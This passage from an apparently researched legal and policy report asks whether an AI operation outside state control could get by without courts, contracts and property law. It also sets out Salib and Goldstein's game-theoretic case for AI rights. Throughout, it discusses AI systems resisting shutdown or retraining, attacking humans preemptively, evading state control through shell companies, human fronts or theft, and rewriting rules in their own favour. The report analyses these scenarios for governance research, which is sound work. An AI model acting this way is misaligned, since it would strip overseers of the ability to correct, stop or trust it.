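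| Treaty protection | Lost (settled) | Available under many treaties, but open to objections (inference) | Only if a treaty partner accepts the AI as the shelter's national (inference) |

### With no legal person behind it

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that the law classes AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. The UK Supreme Court took this view in 2023, in the case of a man who wanted a patent office to name his machine, DABUS, as an inventor. An object cannot own blades or owe money for them, and a deed that transfers land to a buyer with no legal existence is void. Calder's former agent therefore could not make a contract of its own, even if it named New York law in every message it sent.

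An AI operation outside state control would also lack capacity to sue, which is the legal power to bring a case in one's own name. A US federal appeals court considered a similar problem with animals in *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), in which a lawyer sued over naval sonar on behalf of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The court said Congress could let animals sue but had not done so in the statutes at issue. By the same reasoning, a legislature could let AI systems sue, but a judge would probably not allow such a suit until it had done so.

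Private arbitrators could still hear the agent's dispute if the other side agreed. Getting a state to enforce the award would be harder, because the New York Convention covers disputes between "persons, whether physical or legal".

The agent's property might still have a legal owner. If Calder still existed, it would have a strong claim to its software and to whatever the software had earned. If the former owner were an English company that had been struck off the register, its property would have passed to the Crown under a rule called *bona vacantia*, Latin for ownerless goods. The agent might then be using computers that legally belonged to the Crown. In Delaware, whatever remains after a dissolved company has paid its creditors normally goes to its owners. It is unclear who would own what the software acquired after its company ceased to exist.

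### Through a company

A company keeps its legal personality even if its owner loses control of the software that runs it. The company can still own the blades, sign contracts under New York law and have a sheriff seize a customer's goods. The contract entry is only "mostly settled" because courts still have to decide when an AI system's acts count as the company's.

But these services belong to the company, and its owner keeps her legal authority over it even if she can't switch off the software. She can appoint a new manager, tell the bank to stop payments and ask a judge to order the return of the company's property. The software can use the company's rights only as long as she does nothing. If a court accepted the memberless LLC that Bayern proposes, the company would have no owner who could take these steps.

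Going to court would also require human help. In American federal courts, a company can appear only through a licensed lawyer, who takes instructions from the people authorized to speak for it. No court has decided whether software could give those instructions.

A court may refuse to help a company that has broken the law. English courts traditionally turned away claimants who had to rely on their own illegal conduct. The UK Supreme Court relaxed this rule in *Patel v. Mirza* (2016). Patel had paid Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's shares using inside information. The information never came and Mirza placed no bet, but he kept the money. The court ordered him to repay it. Judges now consider the purpose of the broken law, whether other public policies matter, and whether refusing the claim would be proportionate.

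Under that test, a company run by uncontrolled software could probably still enforce some claims. A court would probably make a customer pay for blades it had bought from the company even if the company had failed to file a safety report, but would refuse to help the company recover its share of a fraud from an accomplice.

The company might also have a claim under an investment treaty, since many treaties define a company's nationality by where it is incorporated. The host state could object that the company did no real business where it was incorporated, or that it broke the host state's law when it invested. In *Inceysa v. El Salvador* (2006), a tribunal refused to hear a Spanish company's claim because the company had won its contract with false documents. A state would probably object in the same way to a company that had hidden who or what was running it.

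### Under one state's protection

*From Slaves to Synths?* argues that any state could give an AI system legal personality and that other states would then probably recognize it. A 1991 English case supports the second point. The London police were holding a bronze statue of the god Shiva taken from a ruined temple in southern India, and the temple was one of the claimants. The Court of Appeal let the temple sue because it was a legal person under Indian law, even though English law would not have treated it as one.

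Other courts might be less accommodating. Allowing a temple to recover a statue conflicts with no English policy, whereas a judge in Idaho or Utah would face a statute that expressly denies legal personality to AI. A court can also refuse to recognize a foreign status that offends its public policy. The New York Convention helps a sheltered AI somewhat, because courts applying it judge a party's capacity under the law that applies to that party. But they can still refuse to enforce an award on public policy grounds.

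Treaty protection would also raise a question of nationality. In *Nottebohm* (1955), the International Court of Justice held that Liechtenstein could not bring a claim against Guatemala on behalf of a German-born businessman, because he had so little connection with Liechtenstein. He had obtained citizenship there in 1939 but had lived in Guatemala for decades. In *Barcelona Traction*, the same court determined a company's nationality mainly by its place of incorporation and registered office. A tribunal would have to decide whether to treat an AI system's nationality more like a person's or a company's.

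If a state sheltered the AI operation, its courts could seize only property within its territory. UniCredit obeyed a court in St. Petersburg because it had hundreds of millions of euros in Russia. A small state where few foreign companies keep property could give the AI a certificate of incorporation, but its courts would have little to seize on the AI's behalf.

The sheltering state could also withdraw the AI's legal status or cut off the electricity to any computers on its territory. If it could stop the operation that way, the operation would still be subject to state control, though it would depend on one government instead of several.

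### Property that others can take

An AI system that can't sue can still lose what it holds. In an action *in rem*, Latin for "against a thing", a court decides who is entitled to an object without needing its owner in the courtroom. Alexander and colleagues cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) and point out that such a case lets the court decide who may have the casks but gives the casks no legal standing.

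The United States uses this procedure for civil forfeiture, in which the government asks a court for property connected with a crime. The government must give notice, and any person with an interest in the property may file a claim. Calder's former agent could not file one, because it is not a person. If nobody else filed a claim, the government could win by default.

A human claimant who flees prosecution can lose the right to be heard in court. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Degen v. United States* (1996) that judges could not bar a fugitive from defending his property in a forfeiture case merely because he was avoiding a related prosecution. Congress gave judges that power in 2000, in a statute that covers people who know of a warrant and stay away to avoid prosecution. The statute can also cover a company whose majority shareholder is such a person.

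Both rules matter in the largest forfeiture case the US Department of Justice has ever brought. On October 14, 2025, it filed a complaint in New York against about 127,271 bitcoin (US Department of Justice, 2025). Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice seizes about 15 billion in bitcoin* (2025) puts their value at about $15 billion. Prosecutors also indicted Chen Zhi, founder of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. They accuse his network of using forced labor to run online frauds from guarded compounds.

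According to Blockworks' *DOJ seeks forfeiture of more than $14B in bitcoin*, the coins came from wallets that Chen controlled himself and were already in government custody when the case began. No bank or exchange had held them, so there was none that a judge could have ordered to hand them over.

The case was still in dispute in March 2026. Live Bitcoin News' *Legal battle begins over 127k bitcoin tied to alleged scam network* reports that Chen's lawyers say the coins came from mining, the computing work that earns new bitcoin, and that nobody has traced them to a fraud. Prosecutors had invoked the fugitive rule against Chen, but his lawyers answer that he is no longer a fugitive because he is now in custody in China. The statute exempts people whom another country is holding for crimes committed there.

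This case shows that a state can take some digital money without a bank's help and then make its holder argue to get it back, but not that it can take any digital money it likes. Whoever has the secret keys controls the coins, and prosecutors did not explain in their filing how the government had obtained the keys. Bitcoin Magazine's *U.S. seizes 14 billion in bitcoin from scam* mentions speculation that the coins were stolen from a mining business called LuBian in 2020. If so, Chen may have lost control of them years before the lawsuit. Investigators also had a human suspect and a large business group to study, and an AI operation might have neither.

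A newer case better shows how much can escape. In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On November 23, the US Department of Justice announced that the government was seeking forfeiture of over $1.1 billion of it (*United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). The government acted quickly, but it sought less than a fifth of what the hackers took.

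### Which losses are hardest to replace

The five services are ranked below from hardest to easiest to replace with private arrangements. No study has measured this for AI operations, so the ranking is a judgment based on how other businesses have coped.

1. **Legal personality.** An operation can guard its property with passwords, but it can't make strangers respect its ownership. Nor can it stop the creditors of whoever formally owns its computers from seizing them. Only law binds people who have agreed to nothing.
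2. **Seizure of a debtor's property.** Deposits and reputation can replace this for small, repeated sales, but not for large, long-term debts.
3. **Treaty protection.** Nothing private can make a state pay for a factory it has taken. But many companies invest without a treaty, and an operation with no factories has less use for one.
4. **A neutral forum.** Two AI systems could accept a third as their judge, as diamond dealers accept their club's arbitrators. They would still need a way to make the loser pay.
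5. **A known contract law.** New York's decided cases are public. Any two traders can agree to follow them, whether or not a New York court would hear their dispute.

How much these losses matter depends on what the operation buys. An hour of computing costs little, and the seller can demand payment first. If the computers never start, the operation loses an hour's fee and can go elsewhere. The operation could run for a long time on purchases like this if sellers were willing to deal with it.

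Suppose instead that the operation wants to rent a data center that costs $100 million to build, for ten years at $15 million a year. If it pays annually, it could leave after the first payment, and the builder would have no one to sue for the remaining $135 million. If it pays for all ten years in advance, which would cost about $109 million at a discount rate of 8%, the builder could keep the money and rent the building to someone else. If a court could enforce the lease, neither side would need to fear that the other would break it.

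A deposit would reduce the problem, but both sides would have to trust whoever held it for a decade. The data center also needs land, which the operation could not own in its own name. A power company may have to build a new line that pays for itself only over many years. A lender would want to be able to take the building if the loan went unpaid, and mortgages work because a public register shows who owns the land and which lender is paid first.

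The operation could get all these things through a company, for as long as the company lasted. But the building would then have a known address, and a court could order its seizure. The more an operation invests in things that depend on contracts that must be enforceable for years, the easier it becomes for a state to find and stop it.

### Getting by with little law

An operation that steals has no contract to enforce. The Binance thieves didn't need a court to take the money, and they will have kept most of it even if the government wins everything it has asked for. North Korea shelters its hackers, but this doesn't give the money they steal any legal status abroad. LoPucki expected companies controlled by software to be most successful in crime, and an AI system without a company would have even less for a court to take away.

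A willing human partner could supply much of the rest by signing a lease, opening a bank account under her own name and hiring a lawyer. But the lease and the account would belong to her, so her creditors could seize them and a judge could order her to end them. If she kept the money, the AI system could not sue her, so it would have to rely on her loyalty or her hope of future payments.

Prepayment also depends on sellers who don't ask who is buying. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that states make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. A register would list each AI system as an object tied to an identified legal person, and businesses would accept only registered agents. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits. The plan could still hurt an unregistered operation if the large computing companies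 followed it, because the operation would have to buy from the remaining sellers.

The evidence supports the view that an AI operation could manage without state legal services if it were trying only to survive, or to steal and spend. The evidence is much weaker for an operation trying to build on a large scale, because businesses cut off from courts or banks have mostly needed another state's help.

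### AI agents as users of law

AI systems may want legal services even if they don't care about legal status for its own sake. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) calls them future "consumers of law". In one of his examples, an AI agent working for a startup buys market data that the supplier does not deliver. The agent would want to sue for a refund but could not. Kolt notes that it could ask a human to act for it, and that several websites already let AI agents hire people.

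Kolt also expects AI agents to be subject to law in practice, because their acts will either comply with it or break it. Kolt expects them to help write and enforce the law too, and these roles could conflict. An agent that drafts financial rules might loosen the ones on cryptocurrency so that it or other agents could trade more freely. An operation that had lost access to courts could then try to get the law changed, as companies do.

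He is less sure that penalties would work on such agents. A court might confiscate their assets or order someone to disable them, but agents more capable than humans may be impossible to disable. Their motives may also differ from those of people and companies, and taking an agent's money deters it only if it wants the money for something.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that an AI system would not need to be conscious to have legal personality. Companies, trusts and states are not conscious, but they have legal personality because it helps people assign liability, make long-term contracts and hold assets together. That answers one objection to giving it to AI, but leaves open whether doing so would make people safer.

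### Would rights keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that have their own goals, can plan strategically and are about as capable as humans. They argue that a company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, as the law allows, and that the AI will want to prevent this because either would stop it from reaching its goals.

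Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The payoff numbers are invented, but their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

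If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking too, instead of 0. If humans stay peaceful, AIs get 5,000 by attacking, instead of 3,000. Humans face the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening AIs with punishment adds little deterrence, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a human promise not to shut AIs down would be enough. Suppose AIs accept human control in return for a share of the 5,000 that humans would otherwise take. AIs need more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans need more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. Giving AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500 satisfies both, but if the total were only 3,999, no split would. Humans would also give up something every day they kept the promise, so AIs would have reason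 to expect them to break it.

Contract rights let both sides benefit from trade. In a single sale without courts, each side does better by cheating, so they don't trade and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court can enforce the bargain, both keep it and each gets a payoff of 3. After 1,667 such trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. Property rights would let AIs keep what they earned, and the right to sue over injuries would protect them from people who damaged their property or threatened to delete them.

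Peace would have to come from a long series of small bargains that courts can enforce. A contract not to go to war would be unenforceable if one side broke it and won, because no court would be left to hear the case.

The total of 5,001 gives gains years from now the same weight as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That holds only if the discount is small. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance after each trade that dealings will end, perhaps because humans have shut the AIs down. The AIs can then expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, so they would gain more by attacking, however long the trading could theoretically last. For trade to be the better choice in this model, the chance of dealings ending has to be below six in ten thousand per trade.

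Even with trade, AIs and humans could still end up attacking each other. If AIs expect humans to attack, their best response is to attack first. If peaceful trade is worth only slightly more than 5,000, AIs would have to be about 99.9% sure that humans will keep the peace before choosing peace themselves. If it is worth 10,000, they need to be only about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein recognize that both peace and mutual attack remain possible, and argue that granting AIs rights would help by showing them that humans intend to cooperate.

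The argument also holds only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade can benefit both sides even when AIs are better at every task. An AI system might be able to maintain its own servers but prefer to pay people to do it while it works on something it values more. This shows that some trade would be worthwhile, but not that the gains would be large. If each trade were worth 0.3 to AIs instead of 3, they would need nearly 17,000 trades before peace was worth more to them than attacking.

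In response to the worry that rights would let AIs grow rich enough to win a war, Salib and Goldstein argue that trading would be more attractive than winning unless the war destroyed almost nothing. If a war destroyed 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of taking the rest, each could expect 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights, and would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private.

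*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post that builds on their paper, admits that giving rights to AI systems showing signs of misaligned goals appears risky. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI covered by property law would have its own reason not to help others take human property, because it could be the next victim. This restraint seems more likely if there are many AI systems of similar strength than if one is too strong for anyone to threaten.

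In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman opposes granting AI systems legal personality now. He thinks doing so would obscure who is accountable for harm, and that ordinary liability rules and financial security requirements can fill the present gaps.

Contracts work in Salib and Goldstein's model because a court can make either side pay. If an AI operation is beyond state control and the court can reach only the humans, an AI that takes payment and delivers nothing still gets a payoff of 5, while its customer gets 0. The customer will foresee this and refuse to pay first. Such an operation would therefore gain little from contract rights unless it also placed property where a court could seize it. Rights seem more useful for giving AI systems a reason to stay within the law's reach than for bringing back those that have left it.

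Alexander and Simon doubt that company-style rights would be enough when an AI system's existence is at stake, because a state can revoke them. In the model, the possibility of revocation raises the chance that trading will end. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a stronger guarantee, under which an AI would own, and could never lose, its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves) and the computing power it needs. But creditors could not seize this property, so it would be worthless as security for a loan.

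Alexander and Simon suggest an alternative to both revocable rights and giving up the off-switch. They argue that even if the law someday recognized some AI systems as natural persons, American courts could allow a state to suspend a dangerous one while storing its weights and current state, much as states may quarantine people. Deleting it would be much harder to justify. An AI system that expected suspension instead of deletion would have less reason to attack first, but only if it trusted humans to switch it on again.
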